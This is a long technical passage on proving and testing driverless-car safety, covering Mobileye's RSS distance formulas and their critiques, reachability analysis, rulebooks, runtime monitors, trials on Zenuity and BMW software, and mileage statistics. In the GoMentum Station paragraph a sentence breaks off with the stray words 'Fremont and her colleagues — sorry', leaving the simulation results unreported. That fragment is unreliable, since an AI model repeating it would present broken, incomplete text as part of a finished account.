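Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car travels 10.4 metres before it responds and another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car travels 25 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres, slightly more than a two-second gap. If b_min is 2 instead of 4, the rear car's braking distance doubles and the safe distance rises to about 101 metres.

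The value of b_min depends on the car's brakes, its tyres and the road surface, so the car has to estimate it. If a car assumes 4 and keeps 43 metres back, but the surface allows only 2, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 55 km/h even though it follows its formula exactly, as the car on ice did in the wall example.

The other braking rate, b_max, is an assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake. A higher value covers more vehicles but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary, which in this example requires a gap of 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They argued that regulation should set the parameters, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. Under RSS, then, an authority would have to decide how much braking by other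 cars a driverless car must be ready for, because this cannot be determined by proof.

The proof that a car following RSS never hits the car in front works by induction over time. A situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. A car that starts in a non-dangerous situation cannot crash until the situation becomes dangerous. When that happens, the rear car must make its "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and then brake at b_min or harder. By the definition of d, this prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe. In both cases the car returns to a non-dangerous situation, and the argument repeats.

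RSS extends this reasoning to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and objects hidden from view. The car calculates its response to each road user separately, then applies the strictest limit. This would fail if the rules could require the car to speed up for someone behind it and brake for someone in front at the same time, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to prevent such conflicts.

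RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash, and that there will be no crashes if everyone follows the rules. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all sides, cannot stop the others from driving into it. The car could also injure someone without being responsible under RSS. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, the car may pass at normal speed, and it could hit the pedestrian if they step out when it is too close to stop. The rules do require the car to swerve or brake if that would avoid the crash without causing another. Even so, two cars could both satisfy RSS and injure very different numbers of people.

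### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

The most detailed examination of the formula was *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), which came from a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time. The paper confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision when the rear car has much better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars would stop, and the rear car can hit the front car before then, even if its own stopping point is farther back.

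Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 metres per second, but the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so it needs at least that much room. The Mobileye proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so the theorem still holds, but an engineer who used the formula outside that assumption would get a wrong answer. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover this case.

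Their other objections are harder to address. Friction between the tyres and the road limits braking, and it varies with temperature, water, ice and surface texture. On a downhill slope, gravity pulls against the brakes. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. In principle the car could include all of this in its calculations, but it doesn't have the values, and averages for a stretch of road aren't precise enough. In snow, for example, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

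How hard the front car can brake is uncertain too. Most vehicles cannot brake harder than 1g, or 9.8 metres per second squared, but owners fit better brakes and tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg matters. A falling boulder could also stop the front car faster than any brakes.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe distance in metres for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). This is a selection from their results:

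| Hardest braking by the front car | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1g | Rear car brakes at 0.3–0.4g | Rear car brakes at 0.6–1.0g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
| Over 1g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

Across all conditions in the results, the distances range from 1.4 to 727.2 metres. Always assuming the worst would add more than 700 metres to the shortest distance, compared with the 110 metres it added for the car in the wall example.

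Koopman and colleagues' solution is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small ones, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers prove a safe distance for each, using the worst case within its limits. The car estimates which micro-ODD it is in and switches as conditions change, for example before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather. Koopman and colleagues admit that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but reply that it separates what engineers can prove from what the car can only estimate.

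The separation is useful, but it limits what a regulator could learn from the proofs. They show that the car is safe if it has correctly identified its current micro-ODD, but how often it gets this wrong has to be estimated statistically. Koopman and colleagues also saw a practical advantage for companies, which could start with a very cautious car, perhaps limited to 20 km/h in most conditions, and add faster micro-ODDs as engineers validated them. They thought this could allow safe deployment sooner than waiting until engineers had considered every possible scenario.

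### Could a computer check the proof?

Mobileye's engineers wrote their proofs by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, wanted to use automatic tools, which search for a proof or a counterexample without human help. They restated the simplest RSS rules, for cars on a straight road, and looked at nine tools. None could express the properties, so none could prove them. Some tools couldn't handle the equations of motion, and others required a time limit or a bound on how far the cars could travel. None could represent a controller that acts on delayed information.

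RSS itself does not allow for delayed speed readings. The response time ρ covers the interval between danger and braking, but the rules assume that the car knows the exact current speeds when it decides whether there is danger. If the front car in the 43-metre example has been braking hard for half a second, its speed has fallen from 20 to 16 metres per second and the safe distance has risen to 52 metres. A car using a half-second-old reading would still calculate 43 metres. Roohi and colleagues concluded that cars using the original distances with delayed readings would crash. They weren't sure how to fix this and wanted a formal proof of any repair.

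They did say that the rules could be stated in an interactive theorem prover, in which a person guides the proof and the computer checks each step. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used such a prover, KeYmaera X, a successor to the program that checked the cruise-control proof. They proved that the RSS distances prevent collisions between two cars in the same lane, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other.

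They also proved that no shorter distance is safe, because if the gap is any smaller than d, some sequence of permitted moves ends in a crash. Reducing the 101 metres in the earlier example therefore requires better brakes, better information about the road or a more optimistic assumption about the car ahead, rather than better mathematics.

Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways rules for future research. A car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, so the lengthwise argument doesn't easily extend to sideways motion. Their equations leave out tyre friction, which would have made the proof much harder. The controller in their model still reads exact speeds whenever it makes a decision, so the problem of delayed readings remains. The machine-checked proof shows that the basic rules can be stated and proved, but it doesn't provide a tool that could do this automatically each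 time the software changes.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different complaint about form, that RSS gives its rules as equations of motion, so nobody can use logic to work out what else the rules imply. The paper restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. For example, a car is obligated to avoid aggressive driving and permitted to drive assertively. The restatement covers the car's high-level decisions but not the physics.

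### Calculating everywhere the others could go

RSS gives a car rules for dealing with each neighbour. Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich has developed another approach, reachability analysis, which calculates every position that a road user could occupy at each moment in the near future. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) calculates these positions for an automated car and its neighbours, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances to the car's motion. If the car's possible positions never overlap a neighbour's at the same moment, the car is safe with respect to the behaviour and uncertainties in the model.

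The car makes this calculation while driving because there are too many situations to check in advance. The slides of a research talk, *uncover kick off*, allow for ten surrounding vehicles, each with a position, speed and direction, plus five lanes, the state of the car itself and the grip of the road. If each variable can take only 20 values, there are at least 10⁸¹ situations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, therefore proposed checking each planned path just before the car follows it. They designed the check so that companies could add it to their existing planning software.

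The sets grow quickly. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 or accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, its possible positions after one second cover 5.5 metres of road. After three seconds they cover nearly 49 metres, without allowing for lane changes. With several such cars nearby, the possible positions soon fill the road and leave the automated car nowhere to go.

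One remedy is to leave out illegal behaviour. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a road with a no-passing sign. The program calculates where another car could go and removes the positions the car could reach only by breaking the rule. The smaller set leaves more room for a safe path, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who ignores the sign. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) points out that Althoff's method and RSS both disregard behaviour for which only the other driver would be to blame.

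The other remedy is to look only a short way ahead and always keep a fail-safe manoeuvre available, such as braking to a stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a car that starts with a verified manoeuvre of this kind. At each step, the car looks for a more useful path that would still leave it with a fail-safe manoeuvre at the next step. If it doesn't find one, it carries out the manoeuvre it has already verified, so it never has to follow an unchecked path.

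A fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes gently takes longer than an emergency stop, so the car must predict its neighbours' movements further ahead. The predicted sets grow, more of the car's plans fail the check, and it becomes too cautious for its passengers and for other drivers. Harsher manoeuvres let the car drive more freely, but it brakes hard whenever it has to use one.

### Rules that cannot all be kept

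A fail-safe manoeuvre exists only if the situation was safe to begin with. When a lorry drops its load just ahead, every available path may break a rule. nuTonomy addressed this by ranking the rules, and *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out the mathematics behind the ranking.

In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies, so that the car slows as much as possible even when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less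 badly. No outcome is ruled out entirely, because the car has to do something even when all its options are terrible.

Suppose the car cannot stop before it reaches an obstacle, and there is an oncoming car in the other lane. Censi and colleagues rank the rule against collisions that would be the car's own fault above the rule against collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They write that this captures the idea behind RSS. A rulebook that ranked collisions by the harm they did to people could give a different answer, and the mathematics allows either ranking.

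The car must also choose in milder cases, such as when it can either squeeze past an obstacle within its lane or cross the lane boundary and pass with plenty of room. It stays in its lane if the rulebook ranks that above clearance, and crosses if clearance ranks higher. A rulebook may also leave the two unranked, in which case the company decides.

Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of change to a rulebook never reverse a strict preference it already contains: ranking two rules that had no order, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the very bottom. An authority could therefore publish the most important rules and let companies fill in the rest through such changes, without the risk of companies undoing its priorities. Censi and colleagues thought that the priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate. Their theorem covers only the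 rulebook, and doesn't show that the car's software finds the best path or that the car has detected everything in the road.

*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, found only a few studies of how to rank competing rules. Most of the papers it covered specify only a "safety" property, a technical term for any requirement that something must never happen. "Never leave the lane" is a safety property, although a car that obeyed it could not turn left from a right-hand lane. The review also found no consensus on how far driverless cars should follow formal specifications.

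### Proving the monitor and leaving the driver unproved

It is much easier to prove something about a small runtime monitor than about the large planning program it checks. Several designs use this fact, and Fulton and colleagues' stop-sign example is a simple one.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a fuller version. Each part of the driving software must supply an intended path and a fail-safe alternative. A verifier checks that the car could physically follow the intended path and that the path obeys traffic rules. It then checks that the fail-safe path avoids every position that other road users might occupy in the worst case. The fail-safe path protects the car even when the planner is wrong, as long as the verifier's assumptions hold. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) similarly combines a planner that uses probabilities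 with a worst-case backup.

By 2025, researchers were applying this design to planners they could not verify directly. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and reachability analysis removes the options that could lead to a collision. In parallel, the system calculates fail-safe manoeuvres that bring the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. This addresses a common worry about short predictions, that a car might be safe for the next two seconds but unable to avoid a collision afterwards. The guarantee holds even if the language model makes a poor decision, provided other road users stay within the assumed traffic rules and motion model. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses excessive caution by learning the reachable sets while the car drives.

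A monitor can also check whether a proof applies at a given moment. Strauss and Mitsch used the tool ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the proved model. The monitor compares the model with what the car measures. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that accelerated for one step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash. An alarm caused by ice may come too late, because the fail-safe manoeuvre relies on the same brakes and road.

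Fulton and colleagues' three assumptions about perception, other road users and vehicle motion apply to all of these designs. The group also experimented with ways to relax them. They tested a system, FOSSIL, on the Atari game *Road Runner*, in which a bird collects seed while avoiding a car and a coyote. FOSSIL finds the dangerous objects by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures, and a formally verified monitor blocks moves that would bring the bird too close to them. The rest of the system learns to play from the raw image, so nobody has to describe the seed in logic.

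For the other two assumptions, Fulton and colleagues wanted the car to keep checking its model against events and to correct the model when it was wrong. In video-game experiments that they called exploratory, penalising the system whenever it proposed an unsafe move made it play worse and did not make it avoid danger. Letting it learn the effects of its own actions, and then build new safety rules from what it had learned, worked much better. Objects in a video game look almost the same each time they appear, whereas a child at the roadside may be half hidden, in shadow or carrying an umbrella. They acknowledged that FOSSIL doesn't show that its picture matching is reliable, and that even defining correct vision is difficult. They suggested proving partial properties, such as that an object does not cease to exist when something passes in front of it.

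A monitor that depends on the same cameras as the planner will not brake for a pedestrian whom the cameras miss. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect any object, and that engineers test each system on recorded data. They calculated that about 100,000 hours of driving data would be enough to test for a risk of fatal error as low as one in a billion per hour. The calculation holds only if the systems fail independently, but heavy rain can blind a camera and a laser at the same time.

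## Trials of formal methods on real driving software, and surveys of engineers

Researchers wrote the proofs about following distances and escape manoeuvres for models they had built for the purpose. A few groups have also tried formal methods on driving software that a company was developing, or on cars driven on a track. The methods found real faults and ran fast enough for use in a moving car. However, engineers had to write many of the models by hand, and the best-documented trials used closed tracks and recorded traffic rather than public roads.

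### A lane change to the wrong side

Zenuity, a driving-software company in Gothenburg, was developing a module called the Lateral State Manager to manage lane changes. A planner sends the module a request to change left, change right or do nothing. The module then steps through a series of modes and sends the steering direction to another program. An early formal analysis found a dangerous fault in the module that could, under certain circumstances, make the car signal right, check for traffic on the right and then, once that lane was clear, move left.

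In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (2019), Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian used this fault to try out three tools. All three researchers were at Chalmers University of Technology, and Selvaraj also worked at Zenuity. They checked one requirement, that the car always changes lane to the side it has indicated.

The first tool, Supremica, analyses state machines. The researchers translated the module's MATLAB code by hand into a state machine with 76 locations, 144 transitions and 20 variables. They wrote the requirement as a second machine, which gets stuck if the car completes a lane change that doesn't match its indicator. Together the two machines had 1,522,117 reachable states. In less than a second, Supremica showed that the stuck state was among them. It also produced a sequence of 43 events leading to that state.

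The second tool was TLA+, a language for describing how a system's variables may change from one step to the next. The hand translation was 250 lines long, and the TLA+ checker found the violation in a five-step trace.

The third was SPARK, the language of the SHOLIS helicopter system. SPARK's tools analyse the program itself, so the researchers rewrote the module in SPARK and added contracts, which state what must be true before and after each procedure runs. One contract for the whole module was not enough. When they added contracts to individual procedures, the tools proved most of them automatically but could not prove a few, including the one about the indicator. The code for that one was faulty, but the tools could not show whether the code was wrong or the proof lacked intermediate steps. Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that they should have divided the requirement into contracts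 before writing the code. The developers in Chapman's account, who converted finished code to SPARK, had similar trouble.

Computing power was sufficient, but the module was small and had only a few discrete modes. The researchers warned that these methods might not be enough for the path planner, the controller or the sensing software, whose behaviour is continuous or probabilistic. They also found that no single tool could establish that even this module was correct. For instance, Supremica and TLA+ suit questions about design, while SPARK is better at ruling out errors that crash the program, such as division by zero.

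The hand translation was a bigger problem. Neither Supremica nor TLA+ worked with the company's other development tools, so engineers would have had to maintain a formal model in parallel with the code. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote that deciding how much detail the model needed and stating the property formally were harder than learning the tools. They thought industry would benefit most from the counterexamples, which engineers could turn into ordinary tests.

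### Smaller targets and automatic models

One way to reduce the work is to verify less of the car. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) studies a design for a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h. A main program, which could use machine learning, requests an acceleration, and a small safety controller passes the request on or replaces it. The controller also receives a critical position and speed, such as a stop line and a speed of zero, and must keep the car from exceeding that speed at or beyond that position.

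They proved five versions of this controller safe with KeYmaera X, the prover that checked the basic RSS rules. The proofs hold for any acceleration the main program requests between two limits, so engineers can replace that program without redoing the proofs. The work also exposed dangerous edge cases caused by small changes in the controller's logic. But the proofs assume that another part of the car supplies the correct critical position.

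A proof can also succeed because the model is wrong. KeYmaera X lets a modeller set a condition and discards every run that fails it. If the modeller mistakenly sets the condition "the gap to the car ahead is positive", every crash disappears from the model and even an unsafe controller passes. *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) develops ways to detect subtle modelling errors that would let engineers prove a faulty design safe. The thesis also presents, as a proof of concept, software that automatically learns a formal model of the lane-change module, so that engineers would not have to translate it by hand.

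Sayan Mitra, who had helped to analyse Caltech's van Alice, took another approach to software without a usable model. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) describes DryVR, a tool that needs only a simulator. From a few dozen runs, it estimates how far the outcome could shift if the starting conditions changed slightly. It then widens each simulated path by that margin until the widened paths cover every starting condition in a given range.

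Fan and colleagues applied DryVR to emergency braking, with two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the front one brakes. They divided the initial gap, from 40 to 50 metres, into 10 bands and the rear car's reaction time, from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds, into 17. For each of the 170 combinations, the tool either showed that the cars stay apart or calculated an upper limit on the speed of impact. With a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the limit was 17.5 metres per second (63 km/h). The average limit, weighted by the probability of each combination, was 2.86 metres per second (10 km/h).

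A regulator comparing risks could do more with such a figure than with a proof that one formula holds. But the figure depends on a margin estimated from samples, and that estimate can be wrong. The vehicle was also a demonstration model from the software company MathWorks rather than a real car.

### A safety layer in a BMW

Reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere other road users could go, has had a more realistic trial. Althoff and Dolan demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff later reported 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. Their software checks each planned path and always keeps a verified escape manoeuvre ready. The aim is that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules, a standard that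 *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls "legal safety".

The experiments took place over two days in August 2018 on a fenced BMW site near Munich, in weather ranging from heavy rain to sunshine. Pek (2020) explains in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* that there was no other traffic, for safety. The car's sensors detected foam dummies of a vehicle and a pedestrian, while moving vehicles and the movements of pedestrians were simulated in its computer.

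In one experiment, Pek and Althoff gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a foam vehicle. After seven seconds, at the last moment when it could still guarantee an escape, the verification software took over and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam vehicle. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments, and its computer needed less than 40 milliseconds for each check.

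These results are good evidence that the check can protect a car from its planner's mistakes. They reveal little about perception, because the method assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

Pek and Althoff also tested how often the software would interrupt ordinary driving. On an afternoon in March 2019, they recorded a human driver making four trips on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and a suburb. They later ran the check on the recordings, treating the driver's own steering and braking as the planned path. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6 per cent) failed.

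They examined each failure by hand and judged 47 of them justified. The driver had followed too closely in 26 cases, uncertainty about the car's surroundings was too high in 18, and a pedestrian had suddenly stepped into the road in 3. The other 54 were false alarms. In 33 of these, the software predicted that vehicles would turn across the BMW's path because its model did not yet include right-of-way rules. In 14, the program that calculates escape manoeuvres failed to find one that existed, and the last 7 occurred when a vehicle drove off the map into a parking area.

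The four trips took 23 minutes on average. If this one did too, the false alarms add up to about 12 seconds. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent, and Pek and Althoff thought passengers would not immediately notice it. This is a small drawback given the guarantee, but a test on recorded traffic cannot show how other drivers would react to unexpected braking. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) describes another evaluation by Althoff's group, which also used a virtual environment built from recorded drives in Munich.

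Adding the right-of-way rules would remove most of the false alarms, but the car would no longer prepare for a driver who ignores those rules, as with the no-passing sign.

Pek and Althoff wrote that their technique could go into series production only after authorities had legislated on the safety of autonomous vehicles, which would let manufacturers certify the technique. This supports the explanation that proof did not become the gate because the law never required it, since the researchers had a working prototype, with BMW's support, and were waiting for a legal specification. But a manufacturer could have added the check voluntarily, so the missing law cannot be the whole reason.

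### From simulation to the test track

Formal methods can also help engineers choose tests. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of the site.

In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated partway and walked on. Three numbers could vary: when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the start), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The safety property required the car's centre always to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. This specification is crude, because a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre is only 0.3 metres from the front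 bumper if ahead of the car, but nearly 1.5 metres from its side if beside it.

A program ran 1,294 simulations with different values, and about 2 per cent of them violated the property. Fremont and her colleagues — sorry

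## Driving statistics and scenario tests

The most direct way to find out whether a driverless car is safe is to let it drive and count the crashes. In 2016, researchers in the United States and Germany calculated that this would take hundreds of millions to billions of miles. Some engineers saw this as a reason to use formal proof, but the car industry mostly adopted catalogues of dangerous situations, which it could run repeatedly in simulation.

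### How many miles would be enough

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

Suppose the fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). If the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, λ is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The tester wants n to be so large that such a fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through by luck:

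e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, which had 55 cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

A fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Human drivers average three deaths over 275 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet would have to be about 4.3 times as safe as human drivers to have an even chance of passing.

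A tester who allows for some deaths needs more miles. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's lower rate. The distance needed to show the difference with 95 per cent confidence is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + z)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where z depends on how likely the tester wants the trial to be to detect a real improvement. If the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, an even chance (z = 0) takes about 5 billion miles, and an 80 per cent chance (z = 0.842) takes about 11 billion. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are very hard to show. A fleet 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion miles.

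Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require less driving. Kalra and Paddock give these distances in miles:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no such event in the trial | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
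| A rate 20 per cent below the human one, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), Mobileye chose a much stricter target, a death rate 99.9 per cent below the human one, and calculated that demonstrating it would take 30 billion miles of driving. At 30 miles per hour, that is a billion hours.

Critics' corrections to the statistics change little. *Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the 275 million figure doesn't use it, and a fleet that drove the 5 billion miles would have about 43 deaths on average, enough for the normal distribution to be a reasonable approximation. Driverless Future, a website about the technology, points out that one crash can kill several people,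 so a fair comparison should count fatal crashes. This lowers the human rate by about 8 per cent and lengthens the required distance.

A bigger fleet would help more. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, asks why RAND assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. But somebody would have to allow 100,000 cars onto the road before the evidence existed. A supervising driver in each car would reduce the danger, but would also prevent some of the crashes that the trial needs to count.

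### The approval trap

German engineers reached a similar result and called it the "approval trap". In 2012, German police recorded 3,375 fatal crashes over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one every 210 million kilometres. A car about twice as safe as existing traffic would have to drive 2.1 billion kilometres for a 50% chance of showing that it was safer, and would probably be in about five fatal crashes during the trial. On the Autobahn, where fatal crashes are 662 million kilometres apart, the trial would take 6.6 billion kilometres. Safer roads therefore require longer trials, which is a problem for a company that wants to start with the easiest driving.

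Mercedes drove 36 million test kilometres before it released one generation of its E-Class. This was enough because the car had a driver. Test drivers checked that they could control the car in a sample of situations, and the manufacturer assumed that anyone with a licence would cope with the rest. It did not have to test, for example, whether the owner could recognise a child at the kerb. Without a driver, a car's success in the sampled situations no longer gives the manufacturer reason to expect that it will cope with others. If the manufacturer relies on mileage instead, the car must drive the required distance before release, which the manufacturer could afford only if customers were already driving the car.

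Software updates make this worse, because the miles are evidence only about the software that drove them. Suppose a company's hundred cars cover about 1.8 million miles between monthly updates. If nobody dies in those miles, the company can conclude from the formula above, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. Older miles are still some evidence if the update changes little, but the company then has to show that this is the case. A change that improves the car's response to cyclists may also affect how it responds to motorcycles.

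The number of miles needed to show safety by test driving made proof look necessary. Fan and colleagues began their work on emergency braking with an estimate that test driving could require hundreds of billions of miles, while Waymo's and Tesla's tests had reached around 100 million. They asked whether formal verification could solve this problem. Mobileye offered its RSS formulas for the same reason.

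A proof about braking distances doesn't produce a death rate, so it cannot replace test driving, even though measuring the rate that way would take too long. Driving measures the combined effect of everything that can go wrong, including pedestrians the cameras miss. Kalra and Paddock listed mathematical modelling as one of several possible aids, along with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They expected uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale, and recommended rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

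### How a scenario test works

Scenario-based testing saves miles by leaving out the uneventful ones. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the car must mishandle no more than one in 1,000 of these cut-ins. By the same reasoning as before, a tester needs about 3,000 cut-ins without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the car meets this limit. On the road, the car would have to drive 300 million miles to encounter that many. A simulator can produce them one after another and repeat them after each software update. The result depends on how accurate the simulator is, and the tester also has to know how often cut-ins happen and how they vary in real traffic.

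The German project PEGASUS turned this idea into a procedure. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019 with 17 partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Bosch and the testing firm TÜV SÜD. Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function* puts the cost at about €34.5 million, including €16.3 million of public money. The partners aimed to agree on criteria, tools and scenarios for releasing automated cars. Their example, described in Bosch's *PEGASUS-Schlussbericht*, was a motorway pilot, a system that drives on the motorway but can hand control back to a human.

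Scenario testing starts with collecting driving situations. Slides from PEGASUS (2019) show recordings going into a database in a common format. Engineers also draw on accident records, and they look for hazards by analysing how the system could fail, since a rare danger may not appear in any recording made before the cars are widespread.

Engineers then describe each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes it in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and ranges. For instance, the automated car might travel at 60 to 130 km/h, the other car might be 10 to 60 km/h slower, and the gap might be 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range, and the simulator runs it.

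A logical scenario with ten variables and ten values for each contains 10 billion concrete scenarios, too many to run. Testers therefore choose a sample, and the right way to choose it depends on its purpose. Zhao and colleagues distinguish sampling that tries to cover as much of the range as possible with few tests from sampling that searches for failures. A search for failures deliberately favours the worst cases, which makes it good at finding faults, but it also means that regulators cannot infer the crash rate on the road directly from the share of tests that end in a crash.

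After the simulations, engineers repeat selected scenarios on a test track. They also drive on real roads to check whether the results hold there and whether anything is missing from the catalogue. They compare each result with a pass criterion, which may be a fixed limit or the performance of a reference driver. *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode* divides the method into five main steps that end in an argument for the system's safety. The PEGASUS tests provided evidence for a judgement about safety, not a score that determined it. A later German project, VV Methods, collected data on junctions and roundabouts as well as motorways, according to slides by Mosebach (2022).

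### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Waymo has used real fatal crashes as test scenarios. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) identified 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. It kept the 72 that met its conditions, which included a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or less and a street layout that still matched Waymo's map. Twenty of the 72 involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021).

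An outside engineering firm worked out how everyone had moved before each crash, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and data recorders where they existed. The firm did not know that Waymo would run the simulations or what they were for. Scanlon and his colleagues then distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, 52 times as the initiator and 39 times as the responder.

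If the original driver had been speeding, software that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and might avoid the crash by luck. The researchers therefore shifted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still meet without evasive action. They started the software well before the other vehicle came within range of its sensors, and did not let the other driver brake or swerve. Where they didn't know exactly when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps and reported the worst result.

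The software avoided every crash as the initiator. As the responder, it avoided 82 per cent and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the remaining 8 per cent, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

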